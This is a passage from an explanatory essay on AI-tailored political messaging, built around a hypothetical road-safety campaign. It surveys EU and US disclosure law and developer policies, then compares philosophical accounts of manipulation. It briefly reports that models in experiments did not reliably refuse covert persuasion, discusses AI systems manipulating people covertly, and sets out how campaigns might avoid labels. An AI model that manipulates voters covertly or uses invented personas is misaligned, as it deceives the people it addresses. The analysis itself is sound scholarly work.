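**Emotion recognition.** Article 50(3) requires whoever uses an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it. The Act defines these systems as ones that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, so the rule covers only some emotional tailoring. DLA Piper (2026) gives the example of an AI financial adviser that reads customers' facial expressions and tone of voice for signs of stress. A commercial version of the headset that adapted GPT-4's tone to people's heart rate and pupils would also need a notice, but a model that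 detects anger in a text message would not, because typed words are not biometric data. Even where the duty applies, people are told only that a system is reading their emotions, not what it does with the result.

Article 50(4) requires a visible label on AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, which include politics. The Commission counts a text as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it. This excludes private correspondence and news summaries that a chatbot writes for one user. If that reasoning extends to campaign texts, a message written for one voter would need no label under this rule, but the same argument posted on the campaign's website would need one. No court has tested this, and a regulator might well treat thousands of near-identical messages as a publication.

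Campaigns can also avoid the label on published text if a person reviews it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must at least include checking the facts, and a quick grammar check is not enough. This makes the exception much easier to use for a generic message, which needs one review, than for 10,000 personalised ones. If a campaign approves a master text and then has the model rewrite it in different tones, each version would need its own review, because the Commission treats text that AI reformulates after approval as AI-generated again.

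According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI Generated Content*, Article 50 requires transparency about AI without restricting what people may use it for. Article 50 therefore allows a chatbot to express any degree of anger if it discloses that it is an AI.

### Bots, deepfakes and campaign texts in American law

California's 2018 bot law prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in the state only if the intent is to mislead them about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the message and so influence a vote or a sale. A clear disclosure removes the liability. NPR reported that California requires disclosing AI in the first text, and doing so is the safe course. But the statute defines a bot as an automated online account, and "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or application. A campaign could argue that an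 ordinary text message doesn't appear on either, or that an account whose first message a person wrote is not fully automated.

Chatbot disclosure laws in some other states, such as Utah and Maine, cover dealings with consumers, so they don't fit a message that only asks for a vote.

More than half of US states have passed laws on AI in election messages, but most are about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. A California law that took effect in 2025 requires political committees to label advertisements that contain AI-generated or substantially altered images, audio or video. Michigan's disclaimer rule covers the same three media. New York's definition of deceptive media includes text, but only if it could pass for reality and depicts something that didn't happen. These laws would not apply to the Mill Road texts, however angry their tone, because they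 don't depict anyone or contain anything made up.

Courts have struck down some of the stricter laws. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris challenged two California statutes from 2024. One restricted deceptive AI content about elections, and the other required large platforms to remove or label it. In August 2025 the federal judge John Mendez ruled that the first violated the constitutional right to free speech and that the second conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The first law exempted parody only if it carried a label, and a label of the required size would have filled the video's screen. In Minnesota, challengers failed to get a similar law suspended while their case continued, but the court refused on procedural grounds and did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

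Federal rules on campaign texts are mostly about consent. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act requires consent before anyone uses an autodialler to text a mobile phone. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court limited the term "autodialler" to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Campaigns text people from voter lists, so they can usually avoid the requirement. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an artificial voice under the Act. The ruling restricts AI phone calls but not written messages. The Federal Election Commission decided that year not to write special rules for AI, saying that the existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate or party applies whatever technology is used.

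None of these federal rules prevents a campaign from guessing a voter's politics, the step that makes the Mill Road campaign illegal in Europe. The practice is routine in the United States, where parties have long bought and combined data on voters, and many states include party registration in the public voter file.

### What AI developers allow

Some of the strictest rules on political persuasion are in contracts. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit all political campaigning and lobbying, and prohibit using its services to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Its 2023 policy was more specific, prohibiting campaign material produced in high volume or personalised for particular demographic groups. That description fits the Mill Road campaign.

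OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, tries to separate ordinary persuasion from manipulation. The 2025 versions allow generally persuasive political content, even if it draws on broad characteristics of its audience, but forbid content that exploits the particular characteristics of a person or demographic group for political gain. An argument that would appeal to most conservatives seems acceptable, while one based on a model's inferences about a single voter's fears does not. It isn't obvious whether the rules allow a partisan tone.

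Anthropic banned all campaign and lobbying content until September 2025. It now permits political writing in general but still forbids deception and the targeting of voters. A campaign could therefore ask Claude for a speech, but not for versions aimed at voters it has profiled. Google's policy on generative AI, revised in December 2024, has no general ban on campaigning. It prohibits misleading claims about democratic processes, and passing AI content off as human in order to deceive.

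These policies bind only customers who accept them, and companies can enforce them only when they notice a violation. A single request for an angrier version of a paragraph about road safety looks innocent. The petition experiments also showed that the models don't reliably refuse covert persuasion. A campaign can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, where no developer can see the output.

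The companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for, deal with much larger effects. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, included persuasion among its four main risks. The 2025 version dropped it, and OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches that framework's threshold if someone could use it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. A half-point gain from a better-chosen tone would fall far below this threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has concentrated on weapons and AI that speeds up AI research, and has no comparable threshold for persuasion.

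The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess their most capable models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. It mentions personalised targeting as one means of manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The assessments inform the company and the regulator, but not the people who read a model's text.

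### What readers would learn

The table shows what each rule would reveal to a reader where it applies.

| Rule | AI wrote it | The sender targeted the reader | The sender chose the tone for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU political advertising regulation | No | Yes, with the logic and kinds of data | No |
| DSA, Article 26 | No | Yes, the main parameters | No |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes, for chatbots | No | No |
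| AI Act, Article 50(3) | No | No, only that a system reads emotions from biometric data | No |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Yes, for published text without human review | No | No |
| California's bot law | Yes, in effect, for bots meant to deceive | No | No |
| State deepfake laws | Mostly for images, audio and video | No | No |

The political advertising regulation comes closest to filling the last column. Its requirement to explain the "targeting goals, mechanisms and logic" concerns why someone received an advertisement rather than why it has a particular tone. A strict regulator could read the requirement as including the reason a group got the angry version, but a sponsor could plausibly comply by writing that it aimed the advertisement at adults in the town who are interested in road safety.

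The EU Regulation bans choosing a tone by a person's inferred party, which is the case where an explanation would reveal the most. Sponsors who obey the law therefore have no such targeting to disclose, and those who break it are unlikely to admit it in a transparency notice. This means the EU relies on its limits on data, not on disclosure, to protect people from partisan tailoring. The tailoring that remains lawful and undisclosed is milder, such as choosing a tone by age or town with the person's consent, or a chatbot picking up its user's mood during a conversation. In the United States, the campaign could do all of this, including tailoring by inferred party, without telling anybody.

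### Whether to require disclosure of tone

The main argument for disclosure is accountability. Without it, a candidate can sound furious about immigrants to one half of a town and warmly concerned for them to the other, and neither half can hold the candidate to account. Current rules focus on disclosing AI authorship, although warnings about persuasive intent have worked better in experiments. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) offers general support for stronger rules, though not for such warnings specifically. It found gaps in the EU's rules on online advertising and warned that the spread of AI could make the market's problems worse.

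One argument against requiring disclosure is that politicians have always changed their tone to suit their audience, and it is hard to define when a change is large enough to disclose. It is unclear, for example, whether a message counts as tailored if a volunteer softens it for an elderly neighbour. A model that words every text differently will also produce differences in tone that nobody chose. The measured benefit of personalisation is small, so a burdensome rule is hard to justify, and companies may leave rather than comply, as Meta and Google have done.

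American courts would be a further obstacle to disclosure rules. The Supreme Court upheld requirements to name the sponsor of political advertisements in *Citizens United* (2010), but in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) it protected a woman who handed out anonymous leaflets about a school tax. In 2019 a federal appeals court blocked Maryland from making news websites publish details of the political advertisements they carried. A rule requiring campaigns to label their messages as emotionally tailored would make them describe their speech in terms they might dispute.

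A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. It could require campaigns that text more than, say, 10,000 people to deposit every version in a public archive, along with the criteria for choosing who received each one. Researchers and opponents could then compare the tone, so no official would need to define anger. Volunteers writing to their neighbours would fall below the threshold. When a model words each text separately, the campaign could deposit its instructions to the model and a random sample of the results. The archive would have to leave out anything that identifies a voter, and covert operations would ignore the rule. But ordinary campaigns would have to assume that voters on each side will eventually read what the campaign sent to the other.

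## Where tailoring becomes manipulation

If voters could read the texts their neighbours received, they would learn that the campaign had used two tones, but they would still have to decide whether it had wronged anyone. Critics of tailoring often call it manipulation, while defenders call it ordinary persuasion.

Simon uses a common distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which deceives them. Emotional tone doesn't fit neatly into either category. The anger in a text about Mill Road isn't a reason for a lower speed limit the way a crash count is, but it isn't a false statement either.

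Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. Taken literally, it covers little except hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people imagine them, and leaves out guilt trips and peer pressure. If bypassing judgement means any influence that isn't rational, then dressing up for a job interview counts as manipulation. Philosophers have proposed more precise definitions, but they classify emotional tailoring differently.

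### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as deliberately imposing a hidden influence on someone's decision. Persuasion and coercion are both done openly. If the manager of a car dealership offers overtime pay, or threatens to fire people, the staff know why they are working late. Manipulated people don't fully understand why they acted as they did.

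Manipulation strictly requires only that the influence be hidden. But manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as guilt or a bias in reasoning, and they do this better when they know their target. Susser and colleagues therefore describe manipulative practices as hidden, exploitative and targeted. They judge Cambridge Analytica's work manipulative because it set out to exploit what it knew about voters, who had little chance of realising that the advertisements were tailored to them.

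This account explains why people feel like puppets when they discover that someone has manipulated them. It also fits the experiments in which telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them roughly halved its effect.

But some manipulation seems to happen openly. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, imagines a moderate Republican called Marianne, who knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter are trying to provoke an emotional reaction. She still comes to resent the left more. Klenk also cites the case of a father who tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. He knows that guilt will make her cancel the trip, and he hardly hides what he is doing.

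Susser and colleagues would deny that these cases are manipulation. They compare them to friends parading martinis in front of someone who shouldn't drink. If the person can't resist, the friends have coerced them. If the person can resist but drinks anyway, they have acted on a bad reason. Either way, the person knows what is influencing them and the decision is their own. This reply works better for drinks than for feelings, because taking a martini is a decision and Marianne never decided to feel resentful.

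It is also unclear how much of an influence must be hidden for it to count as manipulation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues think not, because smokers can easily guess why the pictures are there and roughly how they work. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would be hidden enough to be manipulative.

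### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

The philosopher Robert Noggle first proposed a different account in 1996. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) describes manipulation as an attempt to get someone to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion. A belief is faulty if it is false, a desire if the person has no reason to want its object, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense, leaving him with false beliefs and unjustified jealousy. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls Noggle's account the most influential but rejects it.

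The account's advantage is that it can separate good emotional appeals from bad ones. Churchill's wartime speeches and campaigns against texting while driving stir strong feelings, but the feelings suit the danger. However, the account needs a standard for which feelings are suitable. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's own standards, so a campaigner who sincerely but wrongly believes that a child is about to die on Mill Road doesn't manipulate anybody by spreading terror. Other philosophers use an objective standard, under which the campaigner would be manipulating people.

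Susser and colleagues offer a counterexample in which manipulation improves a decision. You plan to spend the evening drinking, though you agree that you shouldn't. Your friends know you worry about your weight, so they share articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, without telling you why. You stay sober. If you later found out, you would probably feel manipulated, even though the articles were accurate and your decision was good.

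Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that people can manipulate using only good arguments. In one of his cases, a man who stands to inherit from his cousin gives the cousin the strongest arguments against the existence of God, knowing that the cousin, who reasons carefully throughout, will lose his will to live if he accepts them. If Gorin is right, a text with true facts and sound logic can still be manipulative because of the sender's purpose.

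Nagging and peer pressure are also hard to explain as ways of causing faulty mental states. A parent who gives in to a nagging teenager may have no false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle's 2025 version of the theory adds acting against one's better judgement as another kind of mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it remains to be seen whether people will find this convincing.

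### Careless influence

Klenk defines manipulation by the sender's attitude. In his view, someone acts manipulatively if they aim to make a person do, think or feel something by some method, and disregard whether the method shows that person any reasons they have to do so. Manipulation in this sense can be open, and the belief it produces can be true.

This covers Marianne's case, since the radicals presumably don't care whether their posts show her any reason for resentment. It also suggests a practical test. Klenk asks whether the designers of a meditation app would have chosen its reminders even if they showed users no reason to meditate. If so, because the reminders keep people using the app, they are manipulative.

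The same test applies to instructions given to a language model. The basic instruction in the large British study of chatbots, to be as persuasive as possible, specifies a result but doesn't require the model to give people reasons. An instruction to give facts and evidence looks better, though a campaign is still careless in Klenk's sense if it chose that instruction only because facts persuaded best and would have switched to flattery if flattery had worked better.

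One objection is that this definition is too broad. Most sellers don't care whether their methods show buyers good reasons to buy, and parents often coax small children without explaining anything. Klenk accepts that both are manipulation but denies that manipulation is always wrong. That position is consistent, but it means calling a campaign manipulative is no longer a criticism in itself.

Suppose a well-meaning volunteer invents a cousin who died on Mill Road so that neighbours will read the crash report. Most people would call this manipulation, but Klenk's definition, read literally, seems to exclude it because the volunteer cares a great deal about whether the neighbours see the reasons.

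### When a model does the writing

Most accounts of manipulation are about human manipulators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content and keeps whatever gets more people to vote for a certain candidate. The algorithm could end up using methods that no person chose but that would clearly be manipulative if someone had. Some philosophers have suggested that manipulation needs no intent, others that software manipulates only in a looser sense, and others that the fault lies with designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it.

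*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The paper proposes that a system manipulates if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person, intentionally and covertly. The words "as though" allow researchers to look for such behaviour without settling whether a model has real intentions. Harm is not part of the definition, so a system can manipulate people for their own good.

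Because this definition requires covertness, it fails to count open guilt trips as manipulation, as does the account by Susser and colleagues. It may also include too much. A tutoring program that quietly adjusts its encouragement to keep a discouraged pupil working has an incentive to change the pupil and doesn't announce what it is doing, but few parents would object.

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish AI that persuades with relevant facts and sound reasoning from AI that exploits biases or misrepresents information. They also separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. If a chatbot frightens someone into supporting a sensible speed limit, that person may benefit from the result, but the chatbot has still interfered with their judgement.

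Good results don't excuse every method, but it is hard to decide what counts as exploiting a bias. Patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of people survive it than that 10% die. A medical chatbot that gives both figures has to put one first, and either order will sway some patients. Its choice doesn't seem manipulative if it isn't trying to steer them.

### When an emotion fits the facts

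Some philosophers think that emotions, like beliefs, can be right or wrong about the world. Fear is right when the danger is real, and anger is right when the injustice is real. Chen and Eger cite the example of a woman who fears a terrorist attack on New York. Her fear is justified if it is based on intelligence reports, but a husband's jealousy is not justified if it is based on a hunch.

On this view, anger can inform a reader's judgement. Suppose parents had twice asked the town council to lower the speed limit on Mill Road, and the council had twice put it off without giving a reason. Someone who read this and felt nothing would arguably have missed something. The crash count shows that the road is dangerous, but the anger draws attention to the council's neglect of it.

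Chen and Eger turn this idea into three questions that readers can answer about an emotional appeal: whether the emotion suits the situation, whether its strength is proportionate to the evidence, and whether it is socially acceptable. They collected human ratings of 1,176 argument-context pairs. Proportion and acceptability were the most closely related to how justified people found the appeal overall. When the context gave a claim no logical support, readers did not always reject the emotional appeal as wholly unjustified. These ratings measure which appeals people accept, and people may accept some that they shouldn't.

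The useful test for the 1964 "Daisy" advertisement is whether the fear it provoked was proportionate to the danger. It showed a small girl counting just before a nuclear explosion, and implied that the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater might start a nuclear war. Noggle notes that people often cite it as a classic case of manipulation, though it is hard to find anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. If Goldwater had been likely to start a war, terror would have been a reasonable response. The dispute is mainly about whether the evidence showed that he was, and the advertisement's image of an explosion isn't evidence either way.

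The opposing worry is about why the sender picked the emotion. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that manipulators are interested in reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason that works is as useful to them as a good one. Senders can treat emotions the same way. If a campaign tests messages that appeal to anger, fear and hope on 10,000 people and sends out whichever works best, the emotion it picks may suit the facts, but only by luck. On another issue, the same method might lead it to pick disgust at immigrants.

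Even an emotion that fits the facts can mislead. In DeSteno and colleagues' experiment on a tax increase, sadness worked partly by making sad events seem more likely. Sadness about a child hurt on Mill Road fits what happened, but it isn't evidence that another child will be hurt. A sad text can therefore help readers understand how bad a crash is but also lead them to overestimate the chance of another.

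Anger can also help people think. In the experiments on angry sources, readers were better at telling strong arguments from weak ones, so a tone chosen for its effect does not always bypass judgement.

Noggle describes a stricter standard from the political theorist Keith Dowding, under which an emotional appeal is not manipulative if the speaker really feels the emotion, and for the reason given to the audience. A politician who privately fears that immigrants will vote for the other party, but frightens voters with talk of crime, fails this test. A language model writing about Mill Road has no child who walks there, so the test would have to apply to the people who use it. This raises the question of whose attitudes count, a problem Noggle sees in any political message with many authors. One staff member may be furious, another may find the fury useful, and the person who approves the text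 may not have thought about it.

### Four versions of the Mill Road text

The accounts are easier to compare on the same message. Suppose again that the council put off the lower limit twice, and that of the eleven crashes, one broke a child's leg and none killed anybody. The campaign could send any of these:

- **The friendly text** goes to everyone. It is warm and short because the campaign found that people understood the proposal better that way.
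- **The angry text** goes only to likely Republicans, in a tone typical of their party. The campaign signs it, and every fact in it is true.
- **The false neighbour** sends the same angry words, but signs them as Dave, a lifelong Republican on Mill Road. Dave doesn't exist.
- **The frightening text** goes to every parent from the campaign. It asks them to picture the phone call and the small shoe in the road. It states nothing false, but it makes a death seem imminent.

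The table shows whether each version would count as manipulative.

| Account | Friendly text | Angry text | False neighbour | Frightening text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | No | Only if the choice of tone counts as hidden | Yes | Probably not, since the scare is obvious |
| Noggle: faulty mental states | No | Not if the campaign thinks the anger is fitting | Yes | Yes, if the campaign knows the fear is excessive |
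| Klenk: careless influence | No | Yes, if the campaign cared only whether anger works | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| Carroll and colleagues: covert incentive to change people | No | Only if the choice of tone counts as covert | Yes | Probably not |
| El-Sayed and colleagues: exploiting biases or misrepresenting | No | Only if party feeling counts as a bias | Yes | Yes |

The accounts agree that the friendly text is not manipulative, but on Klenk's account this depends on the campaign's motive. The same text would be manipulative, on that account, if the campaign had chosen the warm words only because warmth wins votes.

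They also largely agree about the false neighbour. Gorin describes a presidential candidate who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture so that religious voters will think he is like them. The voters use their judgement when they treat shared faith as a reason to trust him, but he has given them false evidence of it. Dave gives similar false evidence of a shared party and neighbourhood, and the invented trauma counsellor on Reddit did so about a profession. The wrong in these cases is mostly deception, and the emotional tone adds little to it.

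The frightening text is a harder case for the hidden-influence account. Gorin also describes a parallel case here, in which officials frighten the public before proposing a security law that will increase their own power. Frightened people give safety too much weight, so the law passes with little opposition. A defender of the account could say that the text hides the true size of the risk from parents. But then the objection is that the fear is out of proportion, which Noggle's account captures more directly.

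The accounts disagree most about the angry text, the purest case of emotional tailoring. It is manipulative by the reasoning Susser and colleagues apply to Cambridge Analytica, because readers don't know that the campaign chose the tone for Republicans, but not by their reasoning about cigarette packets, because anyone can see that a campaign is trying to make them angry about a road. The comparison with cigarette packets seems closer, since readers can see the anger, its cause and the sender's aim in the text itself.

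That would change if the campaign chose the moment as well as the tone. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about identifying when teenagers felt worthless or insecure. Facebook called the report misleading and denied that the document described a way to target advertisements. Susser and colleagues say that aiming advertisements at such moments would be manipulative "beyond any doubt". Sending the angry text to people whose posts showed they were having a bad day would be similar, and few recipients would guess why it had arrived then.

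Even a manipulative text may be justified on balance. Many philosophers think that the wrong of manipulating someone can be outweighed by something more important, such as saving lives. If the frightening text were the only way to prevent a death, sending it might be right. The campaign would still have a reason to look for an honest way first, and here it could simply report the child's broken leg and the council's delays.

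The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes, people don't need to agree on what manipulation is. They can identify the feature they object to and ask whether it is a problem. This works well for the false neighbour, who could be replaced by an honest signature, and for the frightening text, which needs an accurate account of the risk. It helps less with the angry text, because the objection is to why the campaign chose that tone, and changing the words would not remove it.

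### Whether a failed attempt can be manipulative

Tailoring adds little in most experiments, so a campaign might say that its choice of tone didn't work and therefore can't have manipulated anyone.

Susser and colleagues partly agree. They count an act as manipulation only if it succeeds in affecting someone's decision, just as deception, unlike lying, requires that someone end up with a false belief. But success is often impossible to check from outside, so they also use the term "manipulative practice" for a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. This lets them condemn Cambridge Analytica's methods without knowing whether those methods changed any votes.

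The wording leaves a loophole, though. Several large experiments have found little or no effect, so a campaign could argue that no reasonable person should expect a partisan tone to change anyone's decision. That excuse is weak if the campaign chose the tone hoping to change people's decisions.

Klenk avoids the loophole by leaving success out of the definition of a manipulative action. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the salesman has behaved just as badly as if it had worked. Klenk adds that defining manipulation by whether the target notices makes the target partly responsible. It could also lead governments to focus on educating the public and hold senders less accountable. Warnings do help people resist, but senders shouldn't get credit for that resistance.

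It seems best to judge senders by what they attempt, even though the damage depends on the result. Suppose the false neighbour's text changes the vote of one recipient in every thousand. If a million people get it, the campaign has manipulated 1,000 of them and tried to manipulate the rest. Nobody, including those 1,000, can tell whose votes it changed. That makes the damage hard to prove, but it doesn't excuse the campaign.

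### Whether scale adds a wrong of its own

A manipulative text does more damage if it reaches more people. Susser and colleagues point out that online manipulators, unlike offline ones, aren't limited by how many people they can get to know. But this concerns only the amount of harm. For scale to be a separate wrong, sending messages at scale would have to be wrong even when each message is acceptable by itself.

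The best candidate is the loss of public argument. The political scientist William Gorton, whose work Noggle discusses, worries that reporters and fact-checkers can't keep up with all the microtargeted messages. Suppose the council had put off the speed limit because the state was about to rebuild Mill Road, and the campaign didn't know that. If the campaign accused the council of neglect in a leaflet to every house, the council would probably reply in the local paper. If it sent the accusation in thousands of differently worded texts to Republicans, the council might never hear of it. Those readers would then vote without hearing the council's answer, although nobody had lied to them.

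Contradictory messages make this worse. A campaign that tells commuters nobody will be fined, and tells parents that speeders will be fined heavily, is lying to at least one group. The two original Mill Road texts don't contradict each other, since they make the same proposal at the same price. Still, the angry one presents a vote for the measure as a way to rebuke somebody, and the hopeful one presents it as a way to help families, so if the measure passes, the council can't tell which the town meant. This objection is fairly weak, because people have always voted for the same thing for different reasons.

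Scale might also do harm through repetition. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith worried that advertising as a whole pushes people towards private consumption, whatever any single advertisement does. Similarly, even if the anger in each text a Republican receives suits its subject, years of nothing but angry texts might leave that person angrier about politics than the facts warrant, and no single sender would be responsible. None of the experiments on tailored AI messages lasted long enough to test this.

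Defenders of tailoring reply that speakers have always adapted to their audiences. Ancient teachers of rhetoric told their students to choose their words carefully, and every message has some tone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the case of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle Jones to shove a rival for the job out of the door. Likewise, some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse every deliberate use of it. But the analogy doesn't show that choosing a tone is like shoving someone, since a nurse who speaks gently to a nervous patient is also choosing a tone.

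A better answer to the defenders is that older forms of adaptation were easier to expose. A reporter could attend both the union hall and the chamber of commerce. When Mitt Romney told donors at a private event in 2012 that 47% of Americans depended on government, a bartender recorded it, and the remark damaged his presidential campaign. Candidates knew that one audience might hear what they told another, so they had a reason not to say very different things. This is an objection to secrecy more than to tailoring, and a campaign could largely meet it by publishing every version of its messages.

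Door-to-door canvassing is harder to distinguish from what a model does. Canvassers adapt what they say to thousands of people in private conversations that nobody publishes, and hardly anyone thinks this is wrong. But a campaign that gave its canvassers contradictory or dishonest scripts would need many people to go along with it, and one of them might refuse or call a newspaper. A campaign using a model can do the same work with a few staff, so there are fewer people who might object.
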